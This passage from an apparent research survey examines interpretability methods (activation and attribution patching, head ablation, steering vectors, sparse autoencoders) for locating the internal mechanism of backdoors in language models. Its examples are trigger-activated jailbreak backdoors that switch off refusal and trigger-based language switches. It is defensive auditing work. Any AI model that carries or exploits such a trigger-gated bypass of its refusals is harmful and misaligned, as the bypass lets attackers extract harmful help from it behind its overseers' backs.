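They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token in a single layer on harmful prompts without the trigger, and subtracted it on prompts with the trigger. As a baseline, they built vectors the same way from ten sets of 32 randomly chosen heads.

| | No trigger, vector added | Random vector added | Trigger, vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
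|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B**, ASR | 0% → 85.2% | 0% → 6.7% | 75.8% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 71.4% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ASR | 0% → 26.6% | 0% → 0.6% | 78.9% → 55.9% | 78.9% → 73.1% |

These figures come from the layer where each intervention worked best. In Llama, that was layer 5 for adding the vector and layer 16 for subtracting it. Neither intervention had much effect after layer 27. Since an answer without refusal phrases counts as a success, the 85.2% is an upper limit on the share of answers that were harmful.

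In Llama, the vector clearly has a causal effect on refusal, because it can turn refusal off without the trigger and back on when the trigger is present. In Qwen, the effect is real but much weaker. Yu and colleagues compare the vector to a switch.

It is less certain that the trigger operates the same switch. The sum can include heads from anywhere in the network, and for another of the Llama backdoors the strongest head was in layer 30. A layer-30 head's output does not normally pass through layer 5, so adding the vector at layer 5 creates a state that the trigger does not produce. The experiment therefore shows that this vector can cause compliance, but not that compliance normally comes about this way. Similarly, subtracting the vector at layer 16 can remove contributions that later heads have not yet made, which can push the model toward refusal instead of just cancelling the trigger's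 effect.

The baseline is a more serious problem because most randomly chosen heads have little to do with compliance or refusal, so a vector built from them should have little effect. Beating it shows that the 32 heads differ from most heads, but they could be heads that promote agreement whenever the model is willing to help. Adding a vector built from such heads would also make the model answer harmful requests, and subtracting it would make the model refuse them, even if the heads had no particular connection to "SUDO".

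A stronger baseline would use heads with a known role in ordinary compliance. The researcher could rank heads by how much they make the model answer harmless requests, build a vector from the top 32, and scale it to the same length as the backdoor vector. If this vector worked equally well, there would be no reason to think the backdoor vector contained anything specific to the trigger. Another comparison could average the outputs of the backdoor vector's 32 heads over control prompts, which would show how much of the effect depends on the trigger being present.

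The LessWrong forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* later applied both the head ablation and the vector to a different backdoor in Qwen2.5, one that makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

### Ablating attention without removing a head

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) disabled heads more gently, by shrinking each head's queries and keys until it attended equally to every earlier position. The head still passed information along but could no longer attend selectively to the trigger.

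One of their models had a jailbreak backdoor that an attacker had planted through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Disabling a single head in layer 5 or 11 reduced the attack success rate by 97% on average, compared with 19 to 28% for a head in layer 4, 6 or 7. This mechanism looks much more concentrated than the one in Gaperon, where no early head had an effect above about 3%.

But the 97% is an average over all the heads in a layer, so disabling almost any one of them must have stopped the backdoor. If only a few heads read the trigger, disabling the others should have made little difference. Results for a different backdoor, in Qwen2.5-7B, are also oddly uniform, with reductions of about 40 to 43% for every head tested in the critical layer. Any disturbance in these layers may be enough to break the backdoor. In that case, the experiment identifies sensitive layers but not which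 of their heads belong to the circuit. Some of the study's researchers also worked with Yu and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent support for the importance of attention heads.

### Searching for the "Sure" gate

The same search would be easier in some respects to set up for the compliance-only backdoor. Its trigger comes at the end of the user's request, so there is nothing to patch at earlier positions. If the trigger is one token and five formatting tokens separate it from the answer, only six positions remain, and a complete map of the residual stream in a 32-layer model would take 192 patches for each pair of prompts.

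The results at two corners of that map are known in advance. Copying the trigger's own position before the first layer turns the control prompt into the triggered prompt, so recovery must be 100%. Copying the last position after the final layer must also give 100%, because the model computes the first word of the answer from that vector. The rest of the map shows how the signal travels between these two points. It might move directly from the trigger to the last position, or it might first move to one of the formatting tokens. It might reach the last position at an early layer, as in Gaperon, or only near the final layer.

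The nine-token Latin trigger needs several heads to assemble it, but a single-token trigger doesn't. One or two heads might be enough to carry its signal, though fine-tuning could have spread the signal across many. The researcher would patch every head and MLP in the layers where the signal moves, and would do so in both directions, because one direction reveals redundant heads and the other reveals jointly necessary ones. Repeating the patches on matched harmless requests would identify components that promote "Sure" whether or not the request is harmful.

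Path patching could then help decide between the hypotheses about where the gate acts. Suppose the search finds a head that reads the trigger, and late MLPs write most of the refusal, as they do in ordinary models. The researcher would send the head's triggered output only to those MLPs in one run and only to the logits in another. If the trigger blocks refusal, the path through the MLPs should lower the logits of refusal words. If it pushes directly toward compliance, the direct path should raise the logit of "Sure" and leave those of refusal words mostly unchanged. A head could also act through other heads in between, so if both effects were weak, the researcher would need to trace those paths before ruling the head out.

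After listing candidate components, the researcher would patch them all together on requests not used in the search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches of unrelated activations. A failed patch is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an important component can fail the test. The textbook lists reasons this can happen: there may be a redundant circuit, the copied activation may not fit its new surroundings, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over many components.

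The search so far would cover only the first word. To test whether the trigger continues to have an influence after that, the researcher would force "Sure" in both runs and patch again, measuring the log probability of the next several tokens of a compliant answer. If the trigger has little effect once "Sure" is in place, the denominator of the recovery formula is close to zero, and tiny fluctuations produce enormous percentages. Kulumba and colleagues had this problem with scrambled triggers and reported raw logit differences instead. If the raw difference between the two forced runs is also close to zero, there is nothing further to trace.

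## Can gradient-based attribution find the gate more cheaply?

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component it tests. In a model with 1,024 heads, patching each head at six positions takes 6,144 passes for one pair of prompts. Doing so in both directions for 100 pairs takes about 1.2 million passes, not counting any for MLPs. Patching single neurons takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a 1,024-token prompt.

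Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation measures how quickly the output changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, produces this gradient for every activation in the network. Attribution patching multiplies it by the difference between the two runs:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m.$$

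Here $a$ is a component's activation in the triggered run, $a'$ is its activation in the control run, and $m$ is the measurement, such as a logit difference. The result estimates how much $m$ would change if the researcher patched $a'$ into the triggered run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every component. For 100 pairs in both directions, scoring takes about 400 passes instead of 1.2 million.

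### Why a switch is a hard case

The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line between the two activations, but a switch's output changes abruptly. Suppose a gate's output is $\sigma(10(t - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $t$ is the strength of the trigger's signal, 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Moving $t$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.987. The curve is nearly flat at $t = 1$, so the gradient there predicts a drop of only 0.066. The gradient from the control run gives the same prediction, because the curve is equally flat at $t = 0$.

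Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along the whole path between the two activations:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big(a + \alpha(a' - a)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The integral of a slope is the total change, so for this gate the result is exactly 0.987 in size. In practice researchers approximate the integral using a few points, and five evenly spaced ones from $t = 0.1$ to $t = 0.9$ already give 0.991.

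The same method can score the words of a prompt, by starting from a neutral input and moving toward the real one. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that the method clearly picked out a trigger word but highlighted only a diffuse region of text when the backdoor depended on the prompt's length. Word scores don't locate components, so finding the gate requires applying the method to internal activations.

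Measuring logits instead of probabilities removes part of the problem, which is another reason to use them. If the output in the example is a probability, the corresponding logit is $10(t - 0.5)$, a straight line, so the gradient is exact. But every attention head contains a curve similar to the one in the example, and changing the final measurement doesn't remove it.

### Saturated attention

An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function. If $s$ is the score of the trigger's position and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, the weight on the trigger is

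$$\alpha = \frac{e^s}{e^s + Z} = \sigma(s - \log Z).$$

The gate from the example has slope $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which is about 0.01 both when the head gives the trigger 99% of its attention and when it gives a fake trigger 1%. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight becomes large only once the score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6, which brings the weight to about one half. Reaching 99% takes a rise of about 9.2.

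The flat slope affects the scores of the head's queries and keys, and of the earlier components that feed them, because these all act through the head's attention. It does not affect the score of the head's own output. Attribution patching may therefore find the head that reads the trigger but miss what makes that head attend to it.

How much this matters depends on how the gate works. In the experiments in *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole activation, so most of that effect did not involve changes in attention. A compliance gate could be similar, because its trigger is the last word of the request, and a head that always attends to that word could pass on the trigger's signal without any change in its attention weights.

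Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it removed many of the misses they had seen in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model.

AtP* also addresses cancellation. A head might raise the score of "Sure" directly while lowering it by a similar amount through later heads. A small error in estimating either effect can then make the total look like zero when it isn't. AtP* blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

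Redundant positions cause a different kind of miss. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that the gradient for the attention score $s_j$ of position $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k (g_j - g_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the effect on $m$ of giving position $k$ more weight. If every position with substantial weight holds the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are close to zero and so is the gradient. Lowering one score only moves the head's attention to another copy. A trigger could easily produce this situation if early heads copy its signal to several of the formatting tokens before the answer.

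In that case the gradient is accurate for a change to a single score, and patching one score would also show almost no effect. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, flattens the softmax during the backward pass so that the gradient approximates the effect of changing several scores together.

### Scoring connections

Gradients are most useful for edges, the connections between components, because there are so many of them. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, there are about 1.6 million. Edge attribution patching scores the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

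$$I_{ij} = (a'_i - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the input to component $j$. The formula works because components add their outputs to a shared stream, so a change in one component's output becomes an equal change in the input of every later one. A version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, usually five.

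Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these techniques in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on tasks such as the John-and-Mary sentences and multiple-choice questions. To test a proposed circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with those from a contrasting prompt and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The scores below are the average gap between the circuit and the full model over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

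| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random edges** | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| **Edge attribution patching** | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| **EAP-IG** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Exact patching of each edge** | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, while exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching took so much compute that they had to use too few examples, and that testing each edge alone poorly predicts the effect of removing many at once. A method that needs less compute can evidently beat an exact one when it covers more prompts.

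Later methods improved on these results. On the benchmark's other measure, which rewards circuits for including components that promote the right answer, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Discarding these edges worked very well on most tasks but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09.

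None of these tasks involves a backdoor or a refusal. A good score also doesn't mean that a search would return the same circuit twice. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of their combined edges. Some of this variation is real, since the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. When edge attribution patching was used to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An auditor should therefore rerun the search on resampled prompts and give more weight to components that keep reappearing.

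### How large the errors are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components in each task, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread between the largest and smallest true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head in the known circuit for the John-and-Mary sentences ranked 27th by attribution patching and 7th by exact patching. A researcher who checked only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it.

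Most of the error came from the way later layers responded to the patch. The curvature of the patched component itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network, so correcting for it alone made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-order term,

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a,$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps cut it to 3.5%. On factual questions in the same model, the error fell only from 53% to 49%.

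For the example gate, the second-order estimate is 0.39, which is closer than the first-order estimate of 0.066 but still less than half of the true 0.987. With a much steeper gate, both terms would be close to zero. Zhang and Wang's warning score is more useful because it can flag a switch even when both estimates are far too low. It divides the second-order term by the first-order estimate, and values above about 0.3 mark an estimate as suspect. The example gate scores 4.9, and a steeper gate would score higher still.

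Zhang and Wang also found that GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons on individual heads. This is consistent with its success on the benchmark, because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of several changes at once, and this test changed one head at a time. Estimating the joint effect may be more useful for a gate with redundant heads, but GIM's scores poorly predict the effect of patching a single head.

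Exact patches can also correct the gradient-based estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimate tends to recur across prompts for the same task. They measured the errors on some prompts and used them to correct the average estimates on others, which reduced the error in components' average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%. This method should suit the gate because the trigger and formatting tokens stay the same across prompts, but nobody has tried it on a backdoor.

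### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs avoid saturation by simplifying the model. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates their outputs using a small number of active features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the method also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Every remaining interaction between features is then linear, so gradients measure it exactly. The resulting graph shows how strongly each active feature and input token directly affects other features and the output logits. Error nodes represent the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoder does not reproduce.

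Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), used these graphs to examine refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for particular kinds of harmful request fed into a general feature for harmful requests, which promoted refusal. The researchers also traced a jailbreak that spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of other words. The model began to give instructions before it had detected that the request was harmful, and refused only after finishing the sentence. This resembles the text relay, in which an answer continues because it has already begun, but the jailbreak did not involve a trained trigger.

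Freezing the attention patterns is a serious limitation when studying backdoors. If a head attends to the trigger, the graph shows what the head carries from that position but not why it attends there. Comparing graphs for the triggered and control runs doesn't solve this, since each graph is computed with its own attention patterns held fixed. Researchers can partly explain why a head attends to the trigger by splitting its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. Anthropic's team published a method of this kind later in 2025.

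A gate that blocks refusal can also be hard to find in these graphs, because *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building them, includes only features that are active on the prompt. If the trigger turns off a refusal feature, that feature is missing from the triggered graph, and the researcher would have to look for it in the control graph. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, lists suppression as hard to read and reports that only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. A transcoder trained on the unpoisoned model might also miss what fine-tuning added, leaving part of the backdoor in the error nodes.

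### From scores to candidates

Researchers commonly use all these scores to choose candidates for further testing. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), they often rank edges by attribution and then confirm the highest-scoring ones by patching or ablation. Kramár and colleagues patch components one at a time, starting with the highest score, to remove false positives. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to check for false negatives, which lets them put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

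An auditor may not need gradients to search the heads for the "Sure" gate, because with only six positions to cover, they can patch every head on a few dozen prompts. Gradients become worthwhile for the neurons and for the connections between components. The auditor should compute them in both the triggered and control runs, on harmful and harmless requests, and patch any component that scores highly in either run or that the warning score flags. They should also run an exact check on any difference between the harmful and harmless scores, because the same component may be saturated on one kind of request and not on the other.

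## Can the gate be broken down into neurons or sparse features?

Attention heads and MLPs are large units. A single MLP in Llama-3.1-8B contains 14,336 neurons, so a search that ends at one MLP still leaves much of the mechanism unexplained. Researchers have tried smaller units, namely individual neurons and sparse features. Sparse features are directions that a separate network learns from the model's activations.

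### Neurons

An MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector and adds the results to the residual stream. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor may not be able to disable the gate by finding one neuron that responds to the trigger and switching it off. The usual explanation is that a model represents more properties than its activations have dimensions, so each property has its own direction but the directions overlap. A neuron that carries part of the trigger's signal may also help with grammar, for example. Removing it would then damage the model's grammar and leave the rest of the signal intact in other neurons.

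In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made one of the earliest attempts to break down a language-model backdoor, though into whole modules rather than neurons or sparse features. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) to write toxic text after a three-word phrase, and the backdoor worked on 29% of triggered prompts. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average cut this to between 13 and 19%, whereas doing the same to attention in layers 2 to 8 never brought it below 23%. In a toy model with three layers, averaging the output of any one MLP eliminated the backdoor.

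This was early evidence that MLPs matter, but the backdoor was weak and did not have to override a refusal. Activation patching in the toy model was inconclusive, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their results may not hold for stronger backdoors or larger models.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual neurons behind jailbreak backdoors. They flagged a neuron if its average activation on triggered harmful prompts was much higher than on untriggered prompts, or had the opposite sign. Weakening about 0.1% of neurons cut the attack success rate by more than 95% across six models, while the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

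The group must include some neurons that the backdoor needs, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. The rule selects neurons that respond to the trigger, and 0.1% of the neurons in a model like Llama-3.1-8B is still more than 400.

Li and colleagues also compared whole activations in Llama-2-7B. In the first layer, the activations for triggered harmful prompts resembled those for other harmful prompts. They moved toward those for harmless prompts in the middle layers and were closer to them by layer 31. The researchers conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. But late activations also reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a trigger that only blocked refusal could produce the same shift.

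Neurons may be more useful units when studied in groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that are repeatedly important together. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically. The predictions changed very little when the researchers instead kept those six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so in the same layers.

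Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a search that patches one neuron at a time would miss a gate built like this. However, the groups explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) challenges the view that neurons are poor units for describing circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of sparse features. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together, so circuits built from it need about 100 times as many units.

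Neither study involves a backdoor or a refusal. Most of their examples are behaviours that can be identified from the next word alone, such as grammar, arithmetic and stock phrases. Saying "Sure" after a trigger is one such behaviour, but going on to answer a harmful request may not be.

Neurons also exist only inside MLPs. In Gaperon-8B, the residual stream carries the French trigger's signal through the middle layers, where hardly any component adds to it. The stream's individual coordinates have no special role in the architecture, so describing the signal there requires a unit other than neurons or coordinates.

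### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. It encodes an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The function $f$ sets most of the numbers to zero. Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and researchers call the direction together with its activation $z_j$ a feature. A standard SAE learns the weights, biases and directions by minimising

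$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The hope is that an SAE that must describe each activation with a few directions from a large dictionary will settle on the directions that the model itself uses.

Features are useful to an auditor because they can be removed without replacing the whole activation. Patching the last position in Gaperon-8B stops the switch to French, but it also overwrites everything else stored there. Ablating a feature sets its $z_j$ to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

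### Detectors and causal handles in Gaperon

*LLM Forensics*, from a team at the French research institute Inria, applies this idea to the Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained separate SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The larger model's SAEs had up to 131,072 features. Because triggers are rare in Gaperon's training data, the team also trained SAEs on a mixture that raised the share of triggered examples from about 0.02% to 1%.

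To find features that respond to a trigger, they compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 samples of ordinary training text. They scored each feature by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on triggers, and recall $R$ is the share of triggers on which it is active. A perfect detector scores 1. The translation examples screen out features that are active whenever the model has to produce French. None of the three sets contained fake triggers, however, so a high-scoring feature might respond to any out-of-place Latin.

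The researchers then intervened on up to ten of the best-scoring features from each SAE. They ablated them together while the model continued 100 triggered prompts. They also steered the model on 100 English prompts without a trigger, adding one feature at a time:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j.$$

Here $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on ordinary prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A language classifier labelled the continuations. The results below are from layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with SAEs trained on the enriched mixture.

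| Trigger and site | Best $F_1$ | Continuations in the target language after steering | Largest drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **French**, attention | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| **French**, MLP | 1.0 | 2% | 2 points |
| **French**, residual stream | 1.0 | 89% | 79 points |
| **German**, attention | 1.0 | 0% | 1 point |
| **German**, MLP | 1.0 | 0% | 4 points |
| **German**, residual stream | 1.0 | 0% | 92 points |

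Each figure is the best from several SAEs, so figures in the same row can come from different SAEs. In the strongest French run, ablation cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. The classifier labelled 89% of the continuations after ablation as English, which suggests that the model had returned to its ordinary behaviour rather than producing gibberish. Ablating the same number of unrelated active features would be a further check.

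All three sites contain detectors, but at this layer only the residual stream contains causal handles. The Gaperon circuit suggests that this is because the trigger's signal is already in the stream by layer 15 and a single attention block or MLP adds little to it, so removing a feature from that small addition leaves the signal intact. Attention features might well be causal handles in the early layers, where heads read the trigger. The team did not test this in the 8-billion-parameter model, where it trained attention SAEs only at layers 15 and 26.

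Steering and ablation can also give different results. At layer 8 of the 1-billion-parameter model, steering with a feature from an SAE trained on the ordinary mixture produced French on 98% of prompts, but ablation with such SAEs lowered the triggered French rate by at most 5 points. With an SAE trained on the enriched mixture, ablation at the same layer cut that rate by at least 80 points, while steering produced French on no more than 4% of prompts. The trigger therefore does not necessarily work through a feature that can make the model write French. *LLM Forensics* counts a feature as a causal handle if either intervention works. An auditor who wants to know the route the trigger takes should require ablation to work as well.

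For the German trigger in the larger model, ablation also worked much better than steering. Ablation reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but steering produced no German. The researchers point out that German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training data, so one direction may not be enough to produce it. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from SAEs trained without triggered text did steer the model into German.

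Another possibility is that the features that detect the trigger don't specify the language. In the SAE used in the strongest French run, the best detector of the French trigger was also the best detector of the German one. A feature that is active for both triggers can't determine which language the model writes, even if both backdoors need it.

**Late features.** At layer 31, the last in the model, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%. It mostly promoted common French words. A gradient-based score ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts. However, steering with it or the other two candidates never produced more than 3% French, and ablating all three left the French rate essentially unchanged (71% before, 77% after).

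The researchers interpret these features as effects of a choice made earlier in the model. Almost nothing happens after layer 31 except the conversion to logits, so the failed ablation also suggests that the preference for French is spread over many features by then. An auditor who relied on gradient scores alone would have picked the wrong features.

### When the SAE itself breaks the backdoor

In these ablation experiments, the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction, which is never perfect. If the reconstruction loses the trigger's signal, the backdoor stops working before the researcher removes any feature. *LLM Forensics* therefore counts an ablation only if the model, running on the full reconstruction, still switches language on at least half of triggered prompts, and it measures the drop from that rate rather than from the original model's.

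This rule excluded half of the residual-stream SAEs in the layer-15 comparison. One of them contained a feature with an $F_1$ of 1.0 for the French trigger, but the SAE's reconstruction alone reduced French continuations to zero. Without the rule, ablating the feature would have looked like a complete success. The feature's $F_1$ could still be perfect because $F_1$ measures only whether a feature is active, whereas later layers depend on the signal having the right strength and direction.

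Li and Subramani avoid the problem by calculating the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and adding it back. The model's output then stays the same until the researcher ablates something. If $S$ is the set of ablated features, the activation becomes

$$x' = \hat{x} + e - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j.$$

The drawback is that any part of the trigger's signal in $e$ remains, so the backdoor may still work even though the ablated features normally contribute to it. An auditor could run both versions. If ablation restores refusal in both, neither a poor reconstruction nor a signal in the error term can explain the result.

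### Sparse features in a compliance gate

The Gaperon results suggest three roles for features in a backdoor: detectors activate on the trigger, carriers pass its signal forward, and readouts reflect the resulting behaviour. Nobody has published a search for these roles in a compliance-only backdoor. The table below is inferred from the results on language triggers, on the assumption that the gate works similarly.

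| Role | When the feature is active | Ablating it on a triggered harmful request | Adding it to an untriggered harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | At or soon after the real trigger, whether the request is harmful or not | Little effect, if the signal has already moved on | Little effect |
| **Carrier** | Between the trigger and the answer, in the residual stream | Refusal returns | The model complies |
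| **Readout** | Just before any answer that begins with compliance, with or without a trigger | Little effect, or a different first word | "Sure" becomes more likely, perhaps without a harmful answer |

A readout is the easiest of these to mistake for the gate, because it is active on every triggered request that the model answers. Ordinary harmless requests can distinguish the two, because a readout should be active on those as well. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers in Gaperon reuse the model's normal language machinery, and the readouts there are probably part of that machinery.

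The table leaves out a gate that works by turning refusal features off. A search for features that are active on triggered prompts would miss this gate, as would an attribution graph, so the auditor also needs to rank features by how much their activation falls when the trigger is present.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which had a backdoor. They selected features close to the refusal direction and ranked them by attribution patching. They treated features that appeared in all seven categories of harmful request as refusal features, and those specific to certain categories as representing harm.

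Forcing the harm features to negative values reduced the activation of the refusal features by about half in both models. Doing the same to random sets of features 100 times larger reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore seem to feed into refusal features, as the steering experiments on whole directions also suggested.

Yeo and colleagues then looked at harmful requests reworded to seem innocent. When the rewording succeeded in Llama, activation of the refusal features was 40% lower than for a plainly worded version, but activation of the harm features was only 10% lower. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. A trigger that blocks refusal should produce a pattern like Llama's, while one that hides the harm should strongly reduce activation of both sets of features. A result like Gemma's would be hard to interpret in a backdoored model because either mechanism,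 or a mixture of the two, could produce it.

The token positions researchers search also determine which roles they can find. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* searches for refusal features only at the position where the model commits to a response, deliberately leaving out features that react to earlier parts of the input. The same design applied to the gate would favour readouts and could miss the detector at the trigger. An auditor should therefore search every position from the trigger to the first word of the answer.

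### Are sparse features the right units?

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the directions a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four kinds recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions. These three still explained about 71% of the variance because they had found the most common directions.

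This is a serious problem for backdoors, since a good trigger rarely occurs in ordinary text. *LLM Forensics* shows the effect of rarity. At layer 15, enriching the training mixture raised the median $F_1$ for the French trigger from 0.32 to 1.0 across one type of SAE. An auditor who knows the trigger can enrich the data in the same way. Published SAEs for a model such as Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the unpoisoned model, so they may contain refusal features but are unlikely to contain a detector for an attacker's trigger.

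Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language-model activations while keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on feature interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. Success on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the model's own units.

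Another concern is that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested how much this matters in image models by ablating a feature and then its closest match in a second SAE. The two ablations had nearly the same effect for 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting, and for none when the second SAE had random directions. Some features therefore seem to reflect the model itself, but many may depend on the SAE's starting point.

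No comparable test exists for a backdoor, but the choice of SAE clearly mattered in Gaperon. At layer 15, a second type of SAE also produced perfect detectors of the French trigger, but no steering rate above 2% and no ablation drop above 6 points. The German ablation worked with both types. Training often failed to converge on Gaperon-24B, the largest model, so there is no reliable evidence that the method works at that scale.

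In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Bussmann (2025) showed that small SAEs miss information that larger ones capture, and that features in the larger ones often split into combinations of simpler features. There may be no single correct list of features. Leask and Bussmann suggest that SAEs can still be useful if researchers choose the size to suit the task.

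That is a reasonable standard for an audit, because a direction whose removal stops a backdoor is useful whether or not it is a basic unit of the model. Work on refusal gives this standard some practical support. Yeo and colleagues trained classifiers on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, then tested them on new plainly harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. Because the model had in effect treated the disguised requests as harmless, a classifier was counted as right if it did the same. Classifiers that used only the refusal features averaged 86% in Gemma and 75% in Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for classifiers that used whole activations.

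An auditor who knows the trigger can also compute a difference-in-means direction without an SAE. If ablating that direction restores refusal as well as ablating sparse features does, the features are useful mainly for splitting the direction into parts. They pass a harder test if they separate the trigger's signal from the signal for ordinary compliance, so that ablating the trigger's features restores refusal on triggered harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

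## What does comparison with the model before poisoning add?

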